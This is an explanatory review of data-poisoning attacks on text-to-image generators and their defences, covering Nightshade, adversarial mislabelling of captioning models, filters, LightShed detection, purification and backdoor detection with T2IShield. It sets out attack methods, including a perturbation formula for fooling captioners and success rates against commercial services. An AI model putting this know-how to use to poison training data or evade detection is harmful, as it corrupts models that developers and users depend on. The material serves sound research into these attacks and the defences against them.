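The main test can't separate the effect of poisoning more concepts from the effect of adding more poison, because each extra concept brought another 40 poisoned pairs. The increase in AD came entirely from its first term, the average mismatch between pictures and captions, which would also rise if an attacker put all 20,000 poisoned pairs into one concept. The second term, which reflects the shape of the graphs, fell slightly. A better test would keep the total number of poisoned pairs fixed and spread them over different numbers of concepts.

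Ding and colleagues partly filled this gap with a smaller experiment, training models from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with only ten classes. They added 3,000 mislabelled pairs to each poisoned class. With all ten classes poisoned, 37.5% of the data was false, close to the 40% in the largest test on Stable Diffusion, but the model didn't implode. It still drew the right class 43% of the time, compared with 96% for a clean model.

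The researchers think that ten simple associations are easy to learn even when many examples are wrong. If so, a large share of poison isn't enough to cause implosion, and the variety of concepts also matters. The comparison is loose because the images were tiny and the model had a different design. The damage also spread somewhat to clean classes. With two poisoned classes, accuracy on the eight clean ones fell to 62%, although with eight poisoned classes, it was 87% on the remaining two.

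Implosion did occur on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The researchers updated a clean model on 5,000 pairs from 100 classes. With 10 of these classes poisoned, accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%. It fell to 57% with 50 poisoned and to 19% with all 100 poisoned, when the update contained no correct pairs.

#### Some models break more easily

The same poisoned data harmed some models more than others. With 100 concepts under dirty-label attack, 50% of SDXL's images were usable, compared with 18% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's. AD depends only on the data, so it was the same for each model and can't explain the difference. Ding and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the parts that convert between images and latents. Training on high-quality images may have left these parts less able to turn an unusual latent into a sensible image.

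Models trained from scratch also got worse. Their share of usable images fell from 73% to 47% with 250 poisoned concepts and was still about 48% with 500, even though AD kept rising.

### Conflicting lessons

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in backdoors. People often download an image generator, modify it and share it again, so one model could collect backdoors from several attackers. The paper builds on Ding and colleagues' account and attributes implosion to two kinds of conflict.

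One problem occurs when training ties one word to several incompatible pictures. If one attacker connects "dog" to cats and another connects it to toasters, the two sets of samples push the weights in different directions, and neither association becomes stable. A second problem occurs within a picture when the attention patterns of several poisoned words overlap. The network then can't keep each word attached to its own region, and the composition becomes incoherent.

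This is probably what goes wrong, but no proof or experiment isolates either cause. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attackers used separate sets of concept pairs, so direct contradictions over the same word should have been rare. Indirect contradictions could still arise through bleed-through, for example if one attack ties "dog" to cats and another ties "puppy" to toasters.

Their tests include Nightshade as a comparison. Eight simulated attackers used it one after another on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Human raters judged 83% of images from clean prompts correct with 50 poisoned concepts, but only 59% with 500. FID was similar in the two cases, at 22.1 and 21.6, compared with 18.7 for the original model. The attacks succeeded 82% of the time with 50 concepts and 87% with 500. This is some outside evidence that Nightshade works, but it doesn't repeat the original test on SDXL.

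The figures need some caution. Every result for another method in the same table is identical to the last digit across three different datasets, which is unlikely if they were measured separately. Each human score is also based on 100 images, with one rater per image.

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that models implode in different ways, which may explain why FID held steady even though Shan and colleagues' SDXL ended up close to random noise. With 500 concepts under dirty-label attack, 77% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images still passed the test of visual appeal, but only 36% matched their prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost most of its visual appeal but much less of its alignment with prompts. FID can easily miss failures like Stable Diffusion 1.5's, where the images are attractive but show the wrong things.

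## Does machine captioning of training images stop the attack?

Machine captioning stops dirty-label poison by replacing the false caption. It doesn't stop Nightshade, because the perturbed image stays in the training set. It also gives attackers a new target, the captioning model, which can caption images incorrectly.

The survey by Wu and colleagues lists eight machine-captioned generators, from DALL-E 3 in August 2023 to Nvidia's SANA in October 2024. It doesn't cover generators released in 2025 or 2026.

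A developer who mixes machine captions with some of the original alt-text would still let in some dirty-label poison.

### Recaptioning a Nightshade image

Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning against their own attack. They removed the text from every training image, clean or poisoned, and had the captioning model BLIP write new captions. They then trained one model from scratch on the recaptioned images and updated SDXL with them. With 300 poisoned images per concept, the attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points on both models. In a separate test with the same number of poisoned images, the attack on SDXL succeeded 97% of the time, so it probably still worked about nine times in ten after recaptioning.

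The defence did so little because BLIP usually described the altered images correctly. It wrote a caption about a dog for a picture of a dog that the generator's encoder would treat as a cat, which is what the attacker wants. Shan and colleagues think the perturbations don't carry over to captioning models because those models learn different things from image generators. An image generator's encoder learns to reconstruct pictures, so it may depend more on fine detail. Most captioning models build on networks that learn to match pictures with text, which depend more on the overall content.

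BLIP dates from 2022, before any of the machine-captioned generators in the survey. Wu and colleagues still cited this test in 2025 as their evidence that recaptioning doesn't affect Nightshade. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with a newer captioning model.

Shan and colleagues say the defence depends on a robust captioning model that can write the correct text for a poisoned image. It's hard to see how that would help, because "dog" is already the correct text. The sample becomes harmless only if the captioning model makes the same mistake as the generator's encoder and writes "cat", which a more robust model should be less likely to do.

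Better captioning could still weaken Nightshade indirectly by improving the clean data. If every ordinary photo of a dog has an accurate caption that mentions the dog, the poisoned images have to outweigh more clean examples. The size of this effect is unknown.

### Poison aimed at the captioning model

Wu and colleagues developed an attack called adversarial mislabelling, which makes the captioning model write the false caption. The table compares this attack with the two older kinds of poison when an attacker wants the word "cat" to produce statues and the trainer recaptions every image.

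| Type of poison | What the attacker posts | What the captioning model writes | What the generator trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | An unaltered photo of a statue, captioned "a cat" | "A statue" | A statue with the word "statue", which is harmless |
| Clean-label | A photo of a cat, altered to resemble a statue to the generator's image encoder | "A cat" | Statue-like features with the word "cat" |
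| Adversarial mislabelling | A photo of a statue, altered to resemble a cat to the captioning model | "A cat" | A statue with the word "cat" |

In the last row, the attacker doesn't supply a false caption. The posted image looks like an ordinary photo of a statue, and the trainer's captioning software adds the word "cat". The resulting image-caption pair works like a dirty-label sample.

To make such an image, the attacker starts with a statue photo x_s and a cat photo x_c and looks for a perturbation δ that solves

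min over δ of Dist(φ(x_s + δ), φ(x_c)), subject to |δ| < ε

Here φ is the captioning model's image encoder, Dist measures the distance between two sets of features, and ε limits how much any pixel can change. Nightshade would instead perturb the cat photo, using the generator's encoder.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the generator, because the picture actually shows a statue. One captioning model may also supply captions for several generators. But anyone who checks the finished image and caption can see that they don't match, whereas a Nightshade image matches its caption.

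### How often it works

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on the open captioning models LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted it as successful only if the caption mentioned the targeted concept, didn't mention what the picture really showed, and matched a photo of the targeted concept better than one of the real subject. The attack succeeded for 71% to 73% of images from LAION-Aesthetic and 89% to 93% of images from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of more detailed photographs. Wu and colleagues suspect that the plain backgrounds common in LAION images leave less room to hide a perturbation.

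The false captions were about as long as normal ones, so they can't be identified by length. Asking the captioning model for a very short caption or for the most detailed one possible made almost no difference.

Training on false captions from CogVLM corrupted the image generators. With 125 poisoned pairs per concept, the attack succeeded 94% to 99% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it succeeded 58% of the time with 25 poisoned images per concept and 82% with 50.

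These rates assume that the captioning model had already mislabelled every poisoned image. At the measured mislabelling rates, an attacker would need to get about 140 to 175 images per concept into the training set for 125 of them to receive the false caption.

#### Commercial services

A developer might use a private captioning model that the attacker can't examine. The basic perturbations hardly ever work on such models, so Wu and colleagues designed a version to transfer to them. It succeeded against LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81% of the time, but against CogVLM only 19%. In tests on two commercial services, it produced the false caption for 42% of the images on Microsoft's Azure AI and 45% on Google's Vertex AI.

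The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 73% against these services, but that figure measures how often the image model failed after training, not how often the services were fooled. The researchers kept only images that had fooled a service and used them, with that service's captions, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model then failed on the targeted concepts 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The test covered only four pairs of concepts, chosen because the original attack had worked best on them.

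Wu and colleagues informed both companies. Microsoft replied that in its assessment the work had no security impact.

Other kinds of image tampering can also control captions. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) changed about 1.2% of each image and got captioning models to write a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time.

### Simple defences

The trainer can compress or blur a copy of each image, caption the copy, and then train the generator on the original image with that caption. This disrupts the perturbation without lowering the quality of the training images. Wu and colleagues tested three such changes with CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the same four pairs of concepts.

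| Change to the copy | Images given the false caption | Attack success rate on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% |

JPEG compression removed the threat completely in this test. The result for random noise shows that a defence has to be thorough. If about a quarter of the 125 poisoned images per concept kept their false captions, 33 effective poison images remained, which is consistent with the 58% success rate measured earlier for 25 images.

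The trainer can also filter the image-caption pairs after captioning. Wu and colleagues set each filter to discard 5% of the clean data. Filtering by image quality caught 6% of the poison, filtering by caption quality caught 1%, and removing pairs with unusually high training error caught 45%. Using CLIP to compare each image with its caption caught all of it, as one might expect when a picture of a statue has a caption about a cat.

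However, attacks designed with these defences in mind greatly weakened several of them, including JPEG compression and the CLIP filter.

### The cost of purification

DiffPure is a stronger defence. It adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. It reduced the mislabelling rate to 1.7%, even against the attack designed to withstand other defences.

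Purification also removed details that the captioning model needed. The average CLIP score between captions and the original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Trainers often discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would remove over a quarter of the training set. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clean images with captions written after purification, and the results were poor. When they asked for two small birds on rocks by the sea, the picture had no birds.

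Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one Titan RTX, an older graphics processor. At that rate, purifying the 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic would take a thousand of these processors about ten months, though newer hardware would be faster. The researchers used DiffPure's standard settings and a purification model built for ImageNet, so a purification model designed for captioning might do less harm.

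### Making captioning models harder to fool

Some research from 2026 looks for protection that requires fewer resources. None of the studies below trained an image generator on the resulting captions, so they show only whether the captions improve.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) checks whether small alterations change how a captioning model processes an image. It makes ten copies of the image, each slightly altered by cropping, masking, blurring or compression, and compares their features with the original's. The features barely change if the image is clean, but change much more if it has been perturbed. About 95% of clean images pass this check and keep their normal caption. For images that fail, the captioning model describes the original and all ten copies. If the descriptions differ too much, a language model combines them into one caption, keeping the details that most of them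 share.

One defence was tested against the method that Wu and colleagues used as the basis for adversarial mislabelling. On LLaVA, the attack reduced the similarity between the model's captions and human ones from 0.722 to 0.268, and the defence restored it to 0.716. The defence didn't make captions for clean images worse.

The defence also takes fairly little computation. Captioning an image took 1.8 seconds without the defence. With it, captioning took 1.9 seconds for an image that passed the first check and up to 22.9 seconds for one that failed. If 5% of images fail, the average is about 3 seconds. DiffPure took about 45 seconds per image, though on slower hardware.

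Combining captions from altered copies of an image can fail when most of the copies produce the same mistake. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy picture of two motorcycles for which most copies were captioned as showing three, so the combined caption also said three. Poison could exploit this, since the images that Wu and colleagues designed to work across captioning models kept their false captions 70% to 83% of the time after compression, blur or noise. If most copies of a poisoned statue photo are still captioned "cat", the combined caption will probably say "cat" too.

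Newer captioning models may be more resistant even without a defence. The attack that reduced LLaVA's score to 0.268 reduced the score of Qwen3-VL, a more recent model, only from 0.723 to 0.534. This is one attack on one small model, but it suggests that results for LLaVA may not apply to current systems.

#### Asking the question differently

Another approach, described in *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), leaves the image unchanged but rewords the request several ways, breaks it into simple questions about the image, and combines the answers. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions about perturbed images from 44.5% to 75.4%. It did little for captions, whose score fell from 0.858 to 0.753 under attack and rose only to 0.774 with the defence. The defence also more than tripled processing time in a classification test.

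That fits what Wu and colleagues found when they varied the instruction to CogVLM. The perturbation changes how the model represents the image, so its answers to different questions may all be based on the same mistake.

#### Training on perturbed images

Developers can also train the captioning model's image encoder on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an earlier encoder of this kind, FARE, raised the caption score under attack to 0.806, compared with 0.774 for rewording. But it lowered the score on clean images from 0.858 to 0.835. Nearly all the images in a web scrape are clean, so a small loss in caption quality affects most of the training data.

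*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) improved on such encoders with one trained on perturbed images throughout a very large training run on images and text. Under strong attacks, captions from a LLaVA-style model trained around this encoder scored an average of 28 points higher than those from models with earlier robust encoders on CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones people wrote for the same image. Adversarial training of an ordinary LLaVA-style model worsened its results on both clean and perturbed images, so developers may have to replace the image encoder.

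Malik and colleagues also found that randomly changing the image before captioning could make an ordinary model nearly as resistant to attack as the robust ones. In that test, though, the attacker didn't know about the changes.

### Using several captioning models

An image that fools one captioning model often doesn't fool another, so comparing captions from several models seems a natural defence. SANA's developers already caption each image with more than one model, though their aim is better captions. The software then picks one caption at random, with higher odds for those that CLIP scores as a better match for the image.

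Wu and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM and tested it against the version of their attack designed to withstand other defences. With the most random selection, 38% of the poisoned images received a false caption, and the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded 60% of the time. When the software always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99% received a false caption, because the perturbations also caused CLIP to score the false captions higher.

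The attack on the generator then succeeded 84% of the time, less often than with a single captioning model. Wu and colleagues think this is because the selection also gave the clean images better captions. The lower success rate is some indirect evidence that better captions for clean data make poisoning harder.

Instead of choosing the best caption, a trainer could discard any image for which the captioning models name different main subjects. No published study seems to have tested this rule as a defence for image generators, but results for the poison designed to carry over between models give a rough idea of how it might work. That poison fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. If these rates apply to the same images, at least 54% must have fooled both LLaVA and BLIP-3. A two-out-of-three vote would therefore accept the false caption for more than half the poison.

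Requiring all three captioning models to agree would let through at most 19% of poisoned images. That is at most 24 out of 125, close to the 25 that gave a 58% success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1. An attacker could compensate by posting more images, so this rule would make an attack harder but not impossible. The protection also depends heavily on CogVLM being so different from the other two models. Three models with similar image encoders would probably add less protection.

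The trainer would have to generate three captions per image and would lose some clean images whose captions disagree. Losing some of those images might be worthwhile, because captioning models make mistakes even without an attacker. *VIVECaption* (2026) gives an example in which the original caption misidentified the character in a picture. It loosely compares such mismatches to poison and argues that developers should give them more attention when training image generators. Scattered errors should do less damage to any one concept than an attack does, since they don't all link the same word to the same wrong picture.

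## Can poisoned images be found or cleaned before training?

Ordinary data filters can catch most mislabelled pictures but miss more than half of Nightshade's samples. Software trained on Nightshade's output finds them far more reliably. It is less clear whether treated pictures can be made safe for training, and most of the relevant experiments used other image-protection tools.

### General-purpose filters

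Shan and colleagues tested several filters for finding poisoned images before training. They measured each filter's recall (the share of poisoned images it catches) and precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned). Flagging every image would give perfect recall, but nearly all the flagged images would be clean.

The filters in the table wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. The last column gives the calculated number of poisoned pairs that the collected data must contain for the attack to reach an 85% success rate on SDXL despite filtering. Reaching that rate requires 100 Nightshade samples or 750 mislabelled pictures to get past the filter.

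| Filter | Type of poison | Precision | Recall | Poisoned pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | about 190 |
| Image-text alignment | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | about 190 |
| Image-text alignment | Mislabelled pictures | 91% | 89% | about 6,800 |
| Gradient outliers | Nightshade | – | under 32% | under 150 |

To filter by training loss, the trainer runs each pair through an existing model and removes the pairs with the largest errors. Nightshade's samples work by making the network's error large, but they don't stand out enough in a web scrape, which also contains many clean pairs with large errors, such as a photo of a shoe captioned "free delivery on orders over $50". When Wu and colleagues tried this kind of filter on their own poison, it had a similar result, catching 45%.

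An alignment filter removes pairs whose captions fit their images poorly according to a model such as CLIP, so it works well on mislabelled pictures. A Nightshade sample has a correct caption, and its perturbation probably affects CLIP much less than it affects the generator's image encoder. Still, the filter's recall of 47% is well above the 10% expected from flagging 10% of images at random, so the perturbations do lower the alignment score somewhat. Shan and colleagues suggest that a trainer could build an alignment model that responds more strongly to the perturbations, but they didn't test one.

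A gradient filter looks for pairs that would change the model's weights in an unusual way. It had the lowest recall of all, probably because gradients from clean web pairs already vary so much that an unusual one is weak evidence of tampering. Nightshade's samples are powerful because they are consistent with one another, and a filter that scores each pair separately would miss that consistency.

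A trainer could also look for words that have suddenly become more common in captions, since an attack on "dragon" adds captions about dragons. In an update of 100,000 image-caption pairs, about 49 clean captions would contain "dragon", and 100 poisoned ones would triple the count. But the trainer needs a reliable count for comparison, and Shan and colleagues found that thousands of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between two random samples from the same collection.

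Real scrapes vary even more, because people post about different things from month to month. In a collection of 600 million pairs, the estimated 12,500 samples needed to poison "dragon" would raise the word's count by only about 4%, and a popular film could easily raise it more. Even if the trainer correctly detected an excess of "dragon" samples, they still wouldn't know which ones to remove.

### Why catching half the poison isn't enough

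These tests used 300 poisoned samples per concept, so a filter with 47% recall removes 141 and leaves 159. In the bleed-through tests on SDXL, cutting the poison from 300 samples to 100 lowered the success rate only from 97% to 85%, so removing about half of 300 samples weakens the attack very little. When Shan and colleagues removed everything the loss filter flagged, the success rate fell by less than 5 percentage points, and with the alignment filter it fell by less than 4.

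Running several filters together would catch more poisoned images but also discard a lot of clean data. If the loss, alignment and gradient filters made independent mistakes, they would all miss at least 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.68, or about 19%, of the poisoned images and together discard 27% of the clean data. About 57 of the 300 poisoned samples would remain, and in earlier tests 50 were enough for a success rate of 70% to 80%. In practice the filters probably miss many of the same samples, which would leave even more poison.

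Filtering should weaken an attack that uses mislabelled pictures. An alignment filter with 89% recall would leave only about 80 of 750 such pictures, and even 500 had only a weak effect on SDXL.

### The cost of false positives

With a false-positive rate of 10%, a trainer who has 100 million clean images would throw away 10 million of them. The precision figures in the table hide this problem, because precision depends on how much of the tested data is poisoned. For a filter with recall r and false-positive rate f, on data in which poison makes up a share p,

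precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

A filter that catches 47% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones reaches 73% precision (the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned) only if more than a third of the data is poisoned. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and 100 poisoned ones, it would flag about 10,000 clean pairs and 47 poisoned ones, so its precision would be under 0.5%. The trainer couldn't sort the flagged pairs by hand either, since Nightshade's samples look normal.

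Developers do accept some false positives when they filter images for reasons other than poisoning. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset of mainly web images, describes a safety filter that removed any image that at least one of several classifiers flagged. Together with a check against a vetted version of one of the dataset's sources, this filter removed about 2.5 million images, or 2.1% of the pool. A poison filter with a 10% false-positive rate would remove nearly five times that share, even from a dataset with no poison.

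It isn't clear how much this would hurt the finished model. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets containing 0% to 9.6% unsafe images. Filtering out the unsafe images did not measurably worsen FID, alignment with prompts or a score that predicts human preferences.

These are average scores, though, and a loss filter would discard different pictures. It would wrongly discard clean pairs with large errors, which probably include many rare subjects and unusual compositions. Shan and colleagues expect that removing these outliers would harm the model, because they help it handle unusual prompts.

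### LightShed

A trainer who knows which tool produced the poison can search for traces of that tool. *LightShed* describes a detector built on this idea. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on clean pictures to make as many pairs of clean and poisoned images as they like. The difference between the two images in a pair is the perturbation, so the detector can learn from examples where the perturbation is known.

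The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. It learns to suppress the picture's content and reproduce only the perturbation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder reproduces the picture. Given a treated photo of a dog, it should output a faint pattern with no dog in it, and given an untreated photo, almost nothing.

The software then decides whether there is enough of a pattern to flag the image. It does this by calculating the pattern's Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its values are:

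H(δ̂) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here δ̂ is the reconstructed perturbation, and pᵢ is the share of its pixels that have the i-th possible value. A completely blank output has an entropy of 0, and one with four equally common values has an entropy of 2. If the entropy is above a set threshold, the software flags the image. It can then subtract the pattern from the image x to clean it:

x_clean = x − δ̂

*LightShed* reports that the detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. The project page calls the 99.98% figure "accuracy", but it is recall. The developers used images from LAION-Aesthetic. They must have tested at least about 4,000 Nightshade images, because one miss in a smaller set would put recall below 99.98%.

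A filter that flags no clean images in a test may still flag some in a larger collection. If the test also included 4,000 clean images, for example, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.075%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, the filter would wrongly flag up to 450,000 of 600 million clean images. A filter with a 10% false-positive rate would discard 60 million of them.

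The scrape would have to contain about 500,000 Nightshade samples for 100 to get past a detector this good, compared with about 190 for the loss filter. If only one in a hundred posted images reached the scrape, the attacker would have to post 50 million.

The 99.98% figure applies to images from a tool the detector was trained to recognise. *LightShed* also reports that the method generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise poisoned images from different tools. That doesn't show equally high recall for tools absent from training, including new software written by an attacker.

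### Why the perturbations are detectable

Nightshade's perturbations would be hard to tell apart from camera grain if they were like random noise. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* examines their structure. The researchers made four versions of each of nine pictures in different artistic styles: untreated, treated with Glaze, treated with Nightshade, and treated with Nightshade and then Glaze. They ran all 36 images through LightShed without retraining it or changing its thresholds, and recorded what happened in its layers.

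The detector's internal features still grouped the images mainly by what they showed, and the Nightshade images did not all form one separate group. Nightshade treatment made a smaller, characteristic difference within the existing groups, which suggests that the detector has to pick up a regular change on top of the picture's content.

The researchers also analysed the perturbations by frequency. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns that run in different directions and range from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Random noise spreads across all of these patterns, but the perturbations from Glaze and Nightshade were concentrated along directions already prominent in the picture. In a drawing of a tower block, for example, they would mostly follow the horizontal and vertical lines.

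This fits how Nightshade works. It calculates each perturbation from the picture and the encoder, so the result is far from random. Pictures of different things get different perturbations, but the same procedure produces them, and a network can learn what they have in common.

The researchers also added artificial noise to one clean picture, varying the noise's randomness, location and frequencies to find out which properties matter for detection. No single property determined whether LightShed could detect the noise, because their effects interacted.

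Applying Glaze after Nightshade made the treatment easier to detect. The tests used only nine pictures and one detector, LightShed, so the findings may not apply to other detectors.

### Cleaning an image

Purification is supposed to remove the perturbation and keep the picture. LightShed subtracts the perturbation, while several other methods rely on what an image generator has learned about normal pictures. IMPRESS, from 2023, searches for a picture that is close to the treated one and changes little when it passes through a generator's encoder and decoder. A clean photo of a dog should come out almost unchanged, while a Nightshade photo, whose latent has moved towards a cat's, should come out looking different.

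*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* reports that researchers disagree about how well IMPRESS works under realistic conditions. The paper also describes noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a model trained to remove such noise. Noisy upscaling works best on pictures with flat colours and little texture, where the perturbation is easier to separate from the content.

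Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, took a simpler approach, giving treated pictures to general-purpose models that redraw an image from a written instruction and asking them to remove the noise. They used four open models, including SDXL and FLUX, and OpenAI's GPT-4o image model. The open models compress the picture into a latent, add noise to it and then remove that noise, which can also remove a faint perturbation.

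The study covered six protection schemes, but not Nightshade. UnGANable protects photos of faces from deepfake software, and Mist protects artists' styles. SIREN marks pictures so their owner can later tell whether someone fine-tuned a model on them. The other three, PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring, are watermarks.

The SIREN result is relevant to poisoning because SIREN's mark has to survive training. When Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on marked pictures, SIREN's test traced all the generated images back to those pictures. After FLUX had redrawn the training pictures, the test traced only 1.6%. FLUX had less effect on VINE's watermark, reducing its detection rate from 100% to 87.8%.

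The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings treated with Mist, then used CLIP to identify the style of the images it generated. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three predictions for 1.3% of images without cleaning, 48.2% after the paintings were cleaned with an earlier specialised method called INSIGHT, and 74.6% after they were cleaned with FLUX. Even with FLUX, he was the top prediction for only 4.1% of images.

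FLUX made the paintings more useful for training, but the cleaned versions were less like the originals than the Mist-treated ones were. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the Mist versions scored 0.813 and the FLUX versions 0.431.

It is unclear whether redrawing would work on Nightshade images. Most of the open models first compress the picture with the kind of encoder that Nightshade is meant to mislead, so they might preserve or even strengthen the cat-like features. *GLEAN* (2024) describes Nightshade images as disrupting image-to-image models as well as training.

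#### A comparison with LightShed

Pleimling and colleagues also compared their method with LightShed, but only for Mist. They took 100 cat pictures treated with Mist, cleaned them, and divided them into groups of five. For each group, they used textual inversion, which calculates a new word vector to represent the pictures without changing the model's weights. They then generated images from these vectors and asked people to compare the images in pairs.

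In one study, 15 participants preferred images based on clean pictures to those based on LightShed's output in over 85% of pairs. In another, six participants judged GPT-4o's results to be better cats than those from LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively.

That conclusion is open to question, because participants showed no significant preference between images based on clean pictures and images based on uncleaned Mist pictures. Perhaps Mist did little damage in this test, and people disliked LightShed's results because its processing introduced flaws. The first study also used about 20 pairs for each comparison, which may have been too few to detect the damage from Mist.

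People also judged GPT-4o's cats better than the cats based on clean pictures in more than 80% of cases, apparently because the model had improved the pictures while redrawing them. A good-looking result is therefore poor evidence that a method has recovered the original picture.

#### Updated tools

The developers of protective tools can respond to a new purification method by changing their perturbations. According to *GLEAN*, the Glaze team did this after other researchers had some success with noisy upscaling and DiffPure. The team released version 2.1, which it said was more resistant, and pointed out that both methods reduced image quality. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page also lists changes in version 2.1 to resist a new attack. *GLEAN* reports promising results from its own purifier, which was then trained on pictures from that version.

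The trainer has the advantage because artists can't update the perturbation in a picture that someone has already copied, while a trainer can keep the file and try again with better software. Pleimling and colleagues also note that the person protecting an image gets only one chance.

Some newer perturbations hold up better against current purification methods. *BlurGuard* (2025) introduces one that protects pictures from AI editing. The paper tries seven purification methods on each picture and scores the protection against whichever method works best. BlurGuard held up under this test, but older protections failed. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) introduces a protection meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model on someone's pictures, even after the pictures have been purified with a diffusion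 model.

Neither of these is a poisoning tool. Knowing the trainer's method in advance also isn't always enough to protect an image. When Pleimling and colleagues recalculated UnGANable's perturbations to account for redrawing, the redrawing still defeated the protection on 83% of the 17 pictures they tested.

### Is a cleaned image safe to train on?

Software that detects poisoned images at a high rate may still be unable to clean them, because recognising a pattern is easier than reconstructing it accurately enough to subtract it.

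A picture that looks clean may still act as poison. Nightshade's perturbations are hard to see, so a picture's appearance is a poor guide to the features that a generator's encoder will extract. If cleaning removes only part of each perturbation, the remainder could still shift the features of every dog picture slightly towards those of a cat. The attacker would need more samples, but the shifts could add up because they are all in the same direction.

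Only a training run can show whether cleaning stops the attack. A researcher would add a known number of Nightshade samples to a dataset, clean every image, train a model on the result, and prompt it for the targeted concept and related concepts. Training a second model on the uncleaned data would show how much the cleaning helped. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tested a different defence, a more robust image encoder, in a broadly similar way, by fine-tuning a model on 10,000 images that included Nightshade samples.

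The experiments with Mist don't show whether Nightshade images can be found or cleaned before training. Prompt-specific poisoning works by corrupting the model's weights, which textual inversion doesn't change. The Van Gogh test did update a model's weights, but it used only 19 paintings by one artist, with no clean data mixed in.

Filtering has the same limitation, because a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a clean model. In one test, Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four safety classifiers flagged, and 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. That figure doesn't apply to poisoning, because unsafe content is a much broader problem than one corrupted word, but it is a reason to test the finished model as well as the data.

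### Leaving the image out

A trainer who can detect Nightshade images can delete them instead of cleaning them. Deleting a few thousand pictures from a collection of hundreds of millions barely reduces the training data, and the trainer doesn't have to wonder whether cleaning left some of the perturbations behind.

Deleting poisoned images defeats an attacker who wants to corrupt what a model generates for the word "dog", but it may be what a protesting artist wants. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade because artists could otherwise rely only on opt-out lists and instructions not to scrape, which trainers can ignore. If trainers delete every treated image they find, the perturbation works as an opt-out request that they have a practical reason to respect.

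This depends on the trainer choosing to delete the images. LightShed can also try to clean them, so the artist's work may still end up in the training set. Hanna Foerster, the study's first author, said in the University of Cambridge's announcement that artists needed to know "they are still at risk" and that she hoped to help develop better protection.

Deletion also removes only the treated files. If a gallery's website or an older scrape has an untreated copy of the same painting, the detector will pass it as clean.

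Artists who use Nightshade only to keep their own new work out of training could be satisfied if trainers detect and discard the treated pictures. Shan and colleagues aimed more broadly to discourage unauthorised scraping by making it risky. A reliable detector that is inexpensive to run removes most of that risk, because the trainer can discard the treated pictures and keep using everyone else's.

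## Can training resist the poison, or a poisoned model be repaired?

If poison gets past the filters, the most dependable repair is to restore a version of the model from before the attack. More training on clean data undoes the damage only slowly. Researchers have also developed training methods that resist poison and ways of removing what a model has learned, but have tested nearly all of these on other kinds of attack.

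### Why backdoor defences transfer poorly

Many backdoor defences look for a trigger or for the change in behaviour that it causes. A model poisoned on the word "dog" has neither. People often use the word in ordinary prompts, and the model responds wrongly to nearly every prompt about dogs, so there is no normal behaviour on dogs to compare with.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, looked for backdoors in the cross-attention maps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a normal prompt, each word's map follows its own part of the picture. A trigger has to override the rest of the prompt to produce the attacker's picture, and this makes the maps of all the words look alike. The simpler of T2IShield's two detectors measures how much the maps differ:

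F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of words or word pieces in the prompt, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map for the i-th one, and M̄ is the average map. The software flags the prompt if F is below a threshold. The second detector is a classifier that learns from examples how the maps vary together. On new triggers from two backdoor attacks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 88.9%.

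The classifier transferred imperfectly even between those two backdoors. When trained on only one, it detected 67.6% of prompts with the other's triggers, compared with about 86% when trained on both.

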